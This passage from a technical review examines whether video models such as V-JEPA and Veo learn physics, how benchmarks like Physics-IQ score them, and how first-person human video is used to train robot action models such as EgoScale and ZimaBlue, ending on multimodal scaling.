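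At 300 million parameters, the finished model beat V-JEPA 2 by 5.1 points on Kinetics and 1.0 on Something-Something, after training on 1.1 million videos instead of 22 million videos and images. The videos had no captions, but SigLIP had learned from captioned images and the predictor started from part of a language model, so the result doesn't show that unlabelled video is enough on its own. The larger lead on Kinetics, where captions are most useful, suggests that this earlier training mattered.

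In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) also train an encoder on pixels, freeze it, and train a second encoder to predict its features. They report state-of-the-art results on tests with frozen encoders, which is further evidence that feature prediction doesn't need a slowly updated copy of the encoder being trained.

### Successors

Meta's next version, V-JEPA 2.1, puts more detail back into the features. In V-JEPA 2 the loss covered only hidden blocks, so training did little to make the features of a visible block describe that exact spot. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss to visible blocks as well. This ties each feature to a precise place and time, according to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026). The new model also applies the loss at several depths inside the encoder and tokenizes still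 images and video separately.

V-JEPA 2.1 raised the older headline scores only slightly, from 77.3% to 77.7% on Something-Something v2 and from 39.7 to 40.8 on Epic-Kitchens-100. Grasping with a real robot improved by 20 percentage points, which would be about eight more successes out of 40 if the team used as many attempts as in the original experiments. V-JEPA 2.1 combines several changes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new loss. The loss may still have helped, because grasping a cup requires the exact position of its rim, which a model doesn't need in order to recognise "picking up a cup".

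Other researchers are trying to keep features from becoming too uniform. *MotionJEPA* (2026) is designed to stop features from losing information about change over time, and *LeVJEPA* (2026) is designed to train video models without the heuristics that earlier versions used.

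## Whether video generators have learned physics

Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora turn a sentence or a still picture into a few seconds of realistic video, in which dropped objects fall and poured water runs downhill. The generators may have learned something equivalent to the laws of motion, or they may be imitating the many falling objects in their training data. One group of researchers gave Veo dozens of unfamiliar tasks. Another trained small models on simulated balls, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained.

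### How a diffusion model trains

Most video generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to a clip and has a network estimate the noise. In the notation of Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, the noisy clip is

Vₜ = √γₜ · V + √(1 − γₜ) · ε

where V is the original clip, ε is random noise, and γₜ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level t rises. (Here t is not the time within the video.) At γₜ = 0.25, the clip is at half strength and the noise at 87%. In the simplest version, the network p learns to

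minimise ‖ε − p(Vₜ, c, t)‖²

where c is whatever guides the generation, such as the opening frames or a caption. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually working on all the frames together.

The formula has no term for mass or force. But to clean up a blurred ball in one frame, the network has to estimate the ball's position using the other frames, and information about how balls move would help.

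Captions make it harder to tell whether video generators have learned physics. Commercial generators don't learn from unlabelled video alone, because developers train them on clips paired with text so that users can direct them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple. The model may have captured how the scene behaves, or it may just be following a prompt that says the apple falls.

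### What Veo 3 could do without extra training

At Google DeepMind, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction for each of 62 tasks. They had it generate twelve eight-second videos per task and judged for themselves whether each video solved it. These are some of the results for physics and handling objects:

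| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two robot hands open a jar | 100% |
| A person lays a vase on its side | 100% |
| A hand lets go of a rock in water | 83% |
| A silk scarf drapes over a vase | 67% |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap in water | 58% |
| Objects fall on Earth | 50% |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 50% |
| A Bunsen burner heats a material | 25% |
| Fingers rotate two metal balls in a palm | 8% |

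Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo can do a task, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it can do so reliably. Twelve attempts give only a rough estimate of reliability, since six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%. Repeating one scene is also weak evidence of how Veo would handle a different rock.

The paper also includes failures. A falling glass lands without breaking and then turns upright. Two colliding objects stop on contact, and then an invisible force pushes them together. A golf ball enters a vase through a neck that is too narrow for it. Most of these failures involve contact between objects, which V-JEPA also handled poorly in the tests of surprise at impossible events.

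The team scored seven other tasks more systematically, but none of them tested physics, because other benchmarks already did. Veo 3 improved a lot on Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier. On mazes five squares wide and five high, Veo 3 solved 78% within ten attempts and Veo 2 solved 14%. A program checked the videos frame by frame. To count as a success, a red circle had to reach a green one without crossing a wall, and the green one had to stay where it was. If all the mazes were equally hard, 78% within ten attempts would correspond to about 14% per attempt, since

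1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

If some mazes were harder than others, the average per attempt would be higher.

On visual analogies where Veo 3 had to work out how one object had been rotated or reflected and do the same to another, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts made the score worse, so the mistakes were consistent.

Results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Veo had to complete random symmetrical patterns, its success rate ranged from 4% to 68% across ten prompts. The researchers therefore treat their scores as a lower bound on Veo's abilities, which is reasonable for describing what it can do with the right prompt. But someone with a new problem won't know in advance which prompt will work, or which of ten videos to trust.

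Some of the successes may not come from the video model. Google's service passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it was probably the language model that solved the sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the picture alone. They report no such check for the physics tasks, where the language model might have written into the prompt that the rock sinks.

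*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning, including physics, and concluded more cautiously that the model shows "some potential" as a visual reasoner.

### Solving a maze by generating frames

A video can show the solution to a maze by moving a circle along a white path to the exit. Each frame has to look almost the same as the one before, with the circle slightly further along, and the latest frame always shows how far it has got. Wiedemer and colleagues call this "chain-of-frames", by analogy with language models that write out their reasoning.

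This doesn't explain how the model picks the right branch at a junction. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky found in *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) that diffusion models commit to a route early in noise removal. The model may therefore work out the route over rounds of noise removal, each of which revises the whole clip, rather than frame by frame. For long mazes, Newman and colleagues had to chain several generated clips together.

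*ViDecide* (2026) compared ways of generating video by testing models on puzzles larger than any in their training, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into place, with four or five boxes instead of at most three. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of these puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time solved 32% to 51%, and further training raised this to between 38% and 74%.

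These models can't have copied whole solutions, because no training video showed a puzzle that large. They had learned moves they could reuse. But a larger Sokoban puzzle takes a longer sequence of the same few moves, while a ball can travel at a speed that no training video shows.

### Simulated balls with known speeds

Kang and colleagues, at ByteDance and two universities, tested whether video generators learn physics. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve, then trained diffusion models of different sizes on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos, without text. Each model received the first three frames of a new video and generated the rest. The researchers located the balls in the generated frames and calculated the average error in their speed.

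During training, the balls had speeds from 1 to 4 units a second and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The team tested the models on new combinations within those ranges and on balls that were slower, faster, smaller or larger than any in training. For motion at constant speed, the smallest model with the least data had an error of 0.022 within the training range. The 310-million-parameter model with the most data reduced this to 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on perfect videos. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as high as within it.

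More data and larger models didn't reliably help outside the range of the training data. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when its training data grew from 30,000 to 300,000 videos, then rose to 0.358 at 3 million. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

To see what is going wrong, take a ball moving at 5 units a second. The frames are a tenth of a second apart, so the first three might show the ball at positions 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. With x for position and n for the frame number, constant motion means

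xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

so the next position is 2.5, and ten frames after the third the ball is at 7.0. This rule works at any speed. A model that instead imitates the closest training videos would slow the ball to about 4 units a second, and ten frames later it would be at 6.0.

The models in the study probably followed the speed they were shown in part, rather than switching fully to the closest training speed. If the test speeds were evenly spread and a third of the tests changed only the ball's size, always switching to the closest training speed would give an average error of about 0.7. The observed error was 0.427.

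Other experiments support the idea that the models imitate their training videos. When the team left all speeds between 1.25 and 3.75 out of training, balls that started at those speeds tended to speed up or slow down towards the speeds in the training videos. With a narrower gap, the models mostly got the missing speeds right. In another experiment, every training video showed either a red ball or a blue square. Given a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, although no object in the training videos had ever changed shape. The researchers found no exceptions to this pattern in 1,400 tests.

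Kang and colleagues found that the models kept colour most reliably, then size, then speed, then shape. They suggest that the order depends on how many pixels must change to alter each property. Recolouring a ball alters its whole surface, while turning it into a square mostly alters the corners. When they replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball by many more pixels, the model sometimes changed the colour instead. A pixel-based loss may therefore affect which physical properties a model keeps.

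### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better when a test combined familiar things in a new way. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. They kept ten of these combinations for testing. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

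| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

The researchers conclude that the variety of data matters more than the amount. That is plausible, but this experiment can't separate the two because the number of videos increased along with the number of combinations. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

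This test is probably more relevant to everyday uses than the one with unusual speeds. Web video already covers most of the speeds at which people move jars and cups, and a new kitchen is mostly a new arrangement of familiar objects. But combining events is harder in richer settings. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when several physical laws applied in turn, because each event has to start from the position and speed at which the last one ended. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

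### Scores on filmed experiments

Physics-IQ, one of the main benchmarks, uses real footage of 66 events filmed from three angles. As *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes the test, a generator receives up to three seconds of a video and must continue it for five more. The score is based on how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. A score of 0 means no overlap with the real video, and 100 means the generated video differs from it no more than real recordings of the same event naturally differ from each other.

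*Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) improves the written prompts and removes some false signs of motion from the scoring. The most recent scores on it come from *K2V* (2026), which describes a competing method:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large version) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Odyssey 3, using enhanced prompts | 48.8 |
| Cosmos3-Super with Physis-Lang | 48.2 |

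The K2V team reported the top score for its own system. The score is also weaker evidence of what the video generator learned, because a separate planner decides where things should be at chosen moments and the generator only fills in the motion between them.

If a ball in a generated video bounces correctly but slightly late, the video loses points because the ball is in the wrong place. A score of 51 therefore doesn't mean that a generator gets 51% of physics right. *PVBench* (2026) notes that *Physics-IQ* itself describes its measures as proxies for physical quantities. *PVBench* instead estimates such quantities from the generated video and checks them against the laws of physics.

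Several other benchmarks rely on people or vision-language models to judge whether a video looks plausible. The models may be unreliable judges, since *PhysWeep* (2026) found that one model's ratings didn't track physical coherence in the paper's test videos. Visual quality isn't a reliable sign of physical understanding either. *K2V* cites a finding from *Physics-IQ Verified* that the two are largely uncorrelated across current generators.

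*Principia* (2026) tests relationships between objects, which are easier to check. For example, a solid cylinder should reach the bottom of a slope before a thin hollow one, whatever their weights or sizes. With a slope angle of θ and gravity g, their accelerations are

solid: ⅔ · g · sin θ  hollow: ½ · g · sin θ

so the hollow cylinder takes about 15% longer. One video in *Principia* gets this right, but the same generator then makes two blocks travel identical distances after a collision when they shouldn't. In another generator's video the cylinders don't roll at all.

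### Laws, similar cases or captions

There is fairly strong evidence that the models Kang and colleagues trained did not fully learn a physical law. A model that had learned constant motion would have applied it as well at 5 units a second as at 3. But simple copying doesn't explain the results either, because the models were almost perfectly accurate on unseen videos within the training range and could combine events they had only seen separately. They seem to have learned patterns that hold between and around their training examples. A 2026 survey, *World Models*, similarly concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't treat physical laws as hard constraints.

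Captions can't explain this success, because the models had none. Adding a written description of the balls' starting state didn't improve accuracy within the training range and made it considerably worse outside. But that description didn't include what would happen next, whereas one of Veo's prompts was "The objects fall due to gravity". Extra guidance can raise benchmark scores. *PhysVid* (2026) added information about physics to the input of a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, which then beat a 14-billion-parameter one by about 33% on VideoPhy, a test of physical common sense.

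Veo's results are compatible with all three explanations. When it makes objects fall correctly on the Moon, it may be applying weaker gravity, imitating film of astronauts, or following the word "moon" in the prompt. Veo's much larger training set may also have taught it more general rules than small models can learn from cartoon balls. Kang and colleagues further trained Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on internet video, on their videos of moving balls. Its error was 0.05 within the training range and 0.91 outside it, both higher than for their own model trained from scratch. They attribute this to the difference between internet footage and such simple scenes.

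*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) argues that video diffusion models contain more physical information than their output shows, so a model that makes physically wrong videos may still have learned some physics. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) describes what its developers believe is the first video world model to extend learned motion beyond its training range. They leave richer and real-world scenes to future work. If their result holds up, video models fail outside their training range partly because of their design, and developers might fix this without more video.

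An experiment could separate the three explanations by training a large captioned model on balls moving at 1 to 4 units a second, with all the red ones slower than 2. The researchers would then show it balls moving at 5:

| Explanation | Blue ball, no caption | Red ball, no caption | Blue ball, caption says it keeps a high, steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned law | Stays at 5 | Stays at 5 | Stays at 5 |
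| Similar cases | Slows towards 4 | Slows towards 2 | Still slows towards 4 |
| Captions | Speed unreliable | Speed unreliable | Much closer to 5 |

Kang and colleagues ran versions of the tests without captions on their small models, and the results fit the "similar cases" row. When the fast balls in the training videos were blue and the slow ones were red, the models generated videos in which fast red balls slowed down a lot.

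This experiment would be hard to run on Veo, because outsiders don't know which speeds, colours and captions its training data contained. Open models are easier to examine, but they may not produce measurable motion. *PhysWeep* tested one open generator, LTX-Video, on pendulums outside the chosen range, and only one of 110 attempts passed the checks needed to measure the motion.

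## From first-person human video to robot skill

A household robot mostly handles familiar objects at ordinary speeds, where video models do best. But the robot still has to turn what it learns from video into movements of its own arms and fingers. In 2026, several groups tried to teach this with egocentric video, which comes from a camera worn by the person doing the task.

Robot data is scarce because people have to produce it deliberately. In teleoperation, the usual method, an operator steers a robot through a task while a computer logs its movements. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists how much data this has produced. DROID, a widely used collection of robot-arm recordings, took 50 people a year and contains 350 hours. AgiBot World used 100 robots and contains 2,976 hours. The paper puts the whole public supply of robot data at about 20,000 hours, while a single collection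 of first-person video has 100,405 hours from 14,228 factory workers. Both DROID and the factory collection average about seven hours per person, but DROID took a year to collect, and a worker wearing a camera can record seven hours in one shift.

Human hands also differ from robot hands, so developers have to translate human movements into ones a robot can make. Many robots have a gripper that only opens and closes. For these, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, a later project by the same group, measure the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger and calculate

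opening = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

Suppose the fingertips are 1 cm apart when the hand is closed and 11 cm apart when it is open. Gripping a jar lid 8 cm wide then gives an opening of 0.7.

### EgoScale

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) collected 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, workshops and factories, covering 6,015 tasks. Existing software estimated how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were. Another program then searched, frame by frame, for the angles of their robot hand's 22 joints that best matched the person's hand.

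For the arm, they recorded how far the wrist had moved and turned since the start of a short stretch of video:

ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ · Wₜ

Here Wₜ is the wrist's position and orientation at time t, measured relative to the room, so a head turn doesn't look like an arm movement.

Hand-tracking software produced the action labels for EgoScale's video, as the inverse dynamics model did for Minecraft, and in both cases the labels are noisy. EgoScale is therefore evidence about video with inferred actions rather than strictly unlabelled video.

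Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict the hand and wrist movements in the human video, given an image and a written instruction. A short alignment stage then used recordings of people and robots doing the same 344 kinds of tabletop task, with cameras in matching positions. These recordings comprised about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. Finally, the model trained on robot demonstrations of each test task, usually 100 per task.

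The five test tasks were rolling up a shirt, taking one card from a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The full method raised the average success rate by 54% compared with a model trained without the first two stages. On most tasks, the human video alone helped more than the alignment data alone.

The two stages together also let the robot learn new tasks from very little robot data. After one robot demonstration, it folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55%. Models that had skipped either stage failed. Zheng and colleagues call the successful result one-shot transfer, but the model also received 100 matching human demonstrations for each object.

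When the team trained on wrist movements alone, without the finger labels, the robot did poorly on all the tasks. It often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

### What doubling the hours buys

Zheng and colleagues trained models on five amounts of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. They tested each model on human video it hadn't seen, measuring the squared error between the predicted and tracked movements. The lowest loss for each model closely followed

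L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The paper defines D as the number of hours. But the loss would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error, so D probably means thousands of hours. On that reading, the loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Under either reading, doubling the hours lowers the loss by

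0.003 · ln(2) ≈ 0.0021

Zheng and colleagues report no evidence of diminishing returns, which is true per doubling of the data but not per added hour, because each doubling takes twice as many hours as the last. Adding 1,000 hours to the first 1,000 lowers the loss by 0.0021, while adding 1,000 to 20,000 lowers it by about 0.00015, a fourteenth as much. The formula reaches zero loss at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

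For models trained without the alignment stage, the robot's average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, or by roughly 0.1 per doubling. The score gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot succeeded 71% of the time. On the bottle task, a robot that grasps the bottle and gives the cap three continuous turns, but never removes it, scores 0.6.

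The team found that models with a lower loss on human video did better on the robot, and concluded that the loss predicts robot performance. If so, developers could compare models without running a robot. However, the comparison includes only five models, and both loss and robot performance improved with the amount of video, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A better test would compare models trained on the same number of hours but with different losses. In Minecraft, models that predicted human actions better didn't reliably play better.

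Ma and colleagues measured robot success directly in *Open-HumanWAM*. They trained models on 100 to 10,000 hours of human video with hand labels, then trained each on the same 2,500 demonstrations by a simulated two-armed robot. Success across 50 tasks roughly followed

success rate = a + b · log₁₀(H)

where H is the number of hours and a and b come from the fit.

| Test conditions | Gain from ten times the hours | Gain from twice the hours |
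|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 4.4 points | 1.3 points |
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 15.9 points | 4.8 points |
| New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height | 10.2 points | 3.1 points |

Human video mainly helped the robot in unfamiliar surroundings. With an improved model and 50,000 hours of video, success with new backgrounds reached 73.2%, compared with 29.2% for a model without human video. In familiar surroundings, success was around 88% with or without it. Ma and colleagues also cite Dyna-2, a project that extends this kind of training to a million hours and reports its own scaling law.

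Results depend on the variety of the video and the consistency of its labels as well as the number of hours. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues compared adding hours of new tasks and places with adding hours of the same ones. With new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours gave 4.7 points more when the added video was varied. Converting the hand labels from four datasets to the same axes raised success with new backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%, about as much as the formula predicts from nearly four times as much video.

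### World action models

The EgoScale model is a vision-language-action model, while the one in *Open-HumanWAM* is a world action model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* distinguishes them by their starting point. A vision-language-action model starts from a model that answers questions about images, and developers adapt it to output actions. A world action model starts from a video model or another world model, and developers adapt it to represent how a scene will change and to output matching actions. If oₜ is the current image and ℓ is the instruction, the two typically learn

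vision-language-action: p(actions | oₜ, ℓ)

world action: p(future video, actions | oₜ, ℓ)

Vision-language-action models benefit from broad internet knowledge, as NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* explains, so they may be better at working out what an instruction means. World action models can make more direct use of video. Their training loss has two parts:

loss = λ_video · L_video + λ_action · L_action

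The weights λ set how much each part counts. If a clip has no action labels, developers can set the action weight to zero and still train the model to predict the video. A vision-language-action model has no video-prediction target unless its developers add one.

World action models generate a short sequence of actions directly, usually by removing noise, as a video generator does with frames. The planner built on V-JEPA 2 instead tries hundreds of possible actions and keeps the best.

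Predicting future video seems to help the robot act. Ma and colleagues trained one model that could either choose actions from the current image or generate the future video first. With new backgrounds, it succeeded 48.4% of the time without generating the video and 57.0% with it. But generating video takes time, and a robot that reacts slowly may miss an object that has slipped.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* claims that world action models adapt to new robots with fewer demonstrations than vision-language-action models. NVIDIA develops both kinds of model, but this is still a developer's claim about its own research. EgoScale shows that vision-language-action models can benefit from human video too, at least when the video has hand labels.

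Runway, a company known for video generators, has also released a world action model called Praxis-1. Runway says the model learns from large-scale video how objects behave and how tasks unfold. It takes camera images, the robot's state and a task, and predicts the actions needed to complete the task. Runway calls the model state of the art and says its video training gives it a head start on a new robot. Anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model on their own robot, so outsiders can test these claims.

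### Human video compared with robot data

In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues compared human video with robot data. They trained one world action model on 5,000 hours of human video with hand labels and another of the same type on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They tested how well each model predicted the actions in new robot recordings, some of the same 15 tasks and some of 25 others.

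| Training before the robot demonstrations | Loss on the 15 tasks | Loss on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | About 0.010 | About 0.027 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On new tasks, the loss was about 20% lower with human video than with robot data. Even 100 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot data, and those 100 hours produced about half of the total improvement. Adding more robot data barely changed the loss on new tasks, although it helped on the 15 tasks.

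The paper's abstract reports a 24% lower loss and real-robot success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher for pretraining on human video than for no human or robot pretraining. The abstract's phrase "with the same amount of pretraining data" makes this comparison easy to misread. On the real robot, the model with human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones, compared with 40.0% and 0% without it. The paper doesn't report a real-robot test of the model trained on robot data.

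Ma and colleagues kept the model, the number of hours and the later robot training the same, which makes this a fairly strong comparison. But the human video contained more activity per hour, because people move faster than teleoperated robots and pause less. In 100 hours, it had about 45,000 separate movement sequences, against 8,000 in the robot data. The team kept the 25 new tasks out of the robot data but doesn't describe removing them from the human video, so some people in the videos may have been doing those tasks. Covering more tasks is an advantage of broad video, but the possible overlap makes the result weaker evidence that the model can generalise to tasks it has never seen.

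The group later repeated the comparison in simulation for *Open-HumanWAM*, this time measuring whether the robot completed its tasks. With new backgrounds, the robot succeeded 52.3% of the time after training on 5,000 hours of human video, compared with 45.6% after 5,000 hours of robot data. With only 100 hours of either, robot data worked slightly better in unfamiliar surroundings.

These results probably have more to do with the narrow range of existing robot data than with robot data in general. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model trained on 100,000 hours of robot data, completed 57.4% of attempts on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The best world action model in a comparison by Wu, Yang and colleagues (*ZimaBlue*, 2026) completed 49.5%. On combinations of tasks absent from training, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 32.1% and the world action model scored 16.5%. The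 models differ in other ways too, but large amounts of robot data can clearly produce a capable robot, although collecting that data is expensive.

Developers can also combine human video with robot data. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, success on 20 real-world tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no further training for those tasks.

### ZimaBlue and video without hand labels

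EgoScale and HumanScale both depend on hand labels, so ZimaBlue, a world action model from Wu and colleagues at Joy Future Academy, is a better test of video without them. It began as Wan2.2, an open video generator, and learned to predict what happens next in over 120,000 hours of video without action labels. It then trained on about 6,000 hours of data with actions from several robots, and finally on DROID recordings of the robot arm used in the tests.

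The team tested four versions on 12 tasks that were absent from the DROID training:

| Training before DROID | Eight standard tasks | Four tasks with visual changes | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Wan2.2 | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours of robot data | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| 60,000 hours of video, then the robot data | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| 120,000 hours of video, then the robot data | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

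Of the rise from 36.1% to 77.8%, ten points therefore came from labelled robot data, and the other 31.7 came with the video. Wan2.2 had also learned from a large amount of ordinary video, so even the model in the first row had already trained on video. The same is true of the models in *HumanScale* without human or robot pretraining.

All four versions received the same amount of training on the same DROID data. Wu and colleagues don't describe matching the amount of training before that, so some of the gain could come from longer training. The video collection also included robot recordings, simulations, and footage from DROID itself. The experiment shows that a lot of relevant video helped, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of human video.

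The effect of doubling the video is less certain than the effect of adding it. Most of the gain from the second 60,000 hours came from the four tasks with changed lighting, backgrounds or clutter. With ten attempts at each task, successes rose from 14 to 23 out of 40. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty.

*Open-HumanWAM* includes a less encouraging test of unlabelled video. Ma and colleagues trained two models on the same 1,000 hours of video, one with hand labels for about half of it and the other with none. After the same robot training, the model with labels succeeded 34.8% of the time with new backgrounds, compared with 13.0% for the model without labels. Longer training improved the model with labels but hardly changed the other.

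The two results may be compatible. Wu and colleagues used at least 60 times as much video as Ma and colleagues, then trained on thousands of hours of robot data that could connect what the model had learned to actions. Ma and colleagues trained on video and then directly on 2,500 robot demonstrations. Their model also chose actions without access to the future frames it was learning to predict, so better video prediction could improve its actions only indirectly. DreamDojo showed a similar pattern on a different measure: video alone helped less than video with latent actions.

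Training two versions of ZimaBlue on the same 60,000 hours of human video, one with hand labels and one without, would show how much the labels matter at a larger scale. If both did equally well, developers could use footage in which the hands are hard to track. If labels remained important, the supply of useful footage would be smaller. Ma and colleagues kept only 50,000 of their original 104,000 or so hours after screening for hands out of view, unreliable tracking and long periods of inactivity.

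### Touch and force

Hand labels, like the video they come from, don't record force. The robot hand in EgoScale takes target joint angles as commands. A hand controlled this way typically squeezes an object by aiming its fingers slightly inside it, so that they keep pushing after they touch it. Human video shows only where the fingers stopped, so the labels lack this extra push and the robot has to learn it from its own demonstrations.

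ZimaBlue's results on individual tasks fit this explanation to some extent. These are its successes in ten attempts under standard conditions:

| Task | DROID only | With robot data | With 60,000 hours of video | With 120,000 hours of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls and put them on a plate | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Move bread from a toaster to a plate | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Close a microwave door | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
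| Push down a toaster switch | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Video helped a lot with moving bowls and bread. For the microwave door, nearly all the improvement came from robot data. Neither improved performance on the toaster switch, where the robot was already good and had little room to improve. But when the team moved the toaster and added flashing lights, the number of successes rose with more video, from zero to three and then six.

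Wu and colleagues report that the remaining failures include knocking the target out of place, losing contact with it and catching the tablecloth. Missing force data may contribute, but so do slow reactions. When the team added a small, fast network that updates the robot's actions from new camera images, success on the four tasks with visual changes rose from 30.0% to 57.5%. This was a larger gain than they got from doubling the video, and it required no touch data. Further changes cut the time between the robot's decisions from 450 to 33 milliseconds but lowered overall success by 2.8 percentage points.

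Touch sensors could supply some of what cameras miss. Ma and colleagues cite Being-H0.8, which learns from touch as well as first-person video. But recording touch requires special equipment, so this data would be harder to collect than ordinary video.

### How far the tests go

The real-robot tests cover few tasks: five main ones in *EgoScale*, three in *HumanScale* and 12 in *ZimaBlue*. Nearly all take place at a table and last a few minutes at most. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark with 42 tasks, the model that Ma and colleagues trained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded 14.2% of the time after robot training, but only 1.5% of the time on tasks left out of that training. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their model and the best systems to its lack of dedicated components for memory and reasoning, which more video of hands might not fix.

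The teams that built these models also ran most of the tests. *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* come from largely the same group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories. Ma and colleagues note that other projects have found limited or inconsistent benefits from egocentric video, and suggest that the training method explains the difference. They have released their data, code and models, so another laboratory could check.

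## How text and vision scale when trained in one model

Developers usually build robot models on an existing video or vision-language model. In native multimodal pretraining, they train one model from scratch on both text and visual data, hoping each will help with the other. Tong and colleagues included unlabelled video in the training data for such a model. They tested whether the video made the model worse at text, and estimated how much more text and visual data a model needs as compute grows.

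### Competition between kinds of data

Training on pictures changes some of the same parameters that a model uses for text, so adding pictures can make the text worse. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, gave an early formula for this effect. They ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code but not video, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, i and j, they fitted

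L = ½(Lᵢ + Lⱼ) − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the losses expected for models of the same size trained on each kind of data alone, N is the number of parameters, and D is the combined number of tokens. The other values are fitted for each pair. S is the maximum benefit of training on both kinds together, and the last two terms are the harm from sharing a model. The harm shrinks as the model and its data grow, so a combination that hurts performance in a small model may improve it in a large one. For speech and text, the formula predicted that the net harm would disappear at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, and a model of that size did outperform separate speech and text models.

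Tong and colleagues mixed text and pictures in one sequence. Their model predicts the next token of text, as a language model does. For each picture or video frame, it learns to remove added noise, much as video generators do. The total loss is

L = L_text + 3 · L_vision

The standard model has 2.3 billion parameters, but each token uses only 1.5 billion of them because text and pictures share some layers and use separate ones for the rest. This network was trained from scratch, but it receives pictures through SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder that had already been trained on captions.

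The training data consisted of web text, video without text, captioned images, and video paired with actions. Most of the video came from YouTube, but some came from curated collections such as Something-Something, used without their labels.

### What video and captions do to text

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data, in various mixtures. They compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

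On web text like that in training, the model trained on text and unlabelled video did slightly better than the one trained on text alone. The model trained with captioned images did worst, and the one trained with video, captioned images and actions together did only slightly worse than text alone. On a private collection of notes, which resembled the training text less, every mixture did worse than text alone, though adding video did the least harm. Video therefore didn't hurt the model's performance on familiar kinds of text, but it may have made the model a little worse at unfamiliar writing.

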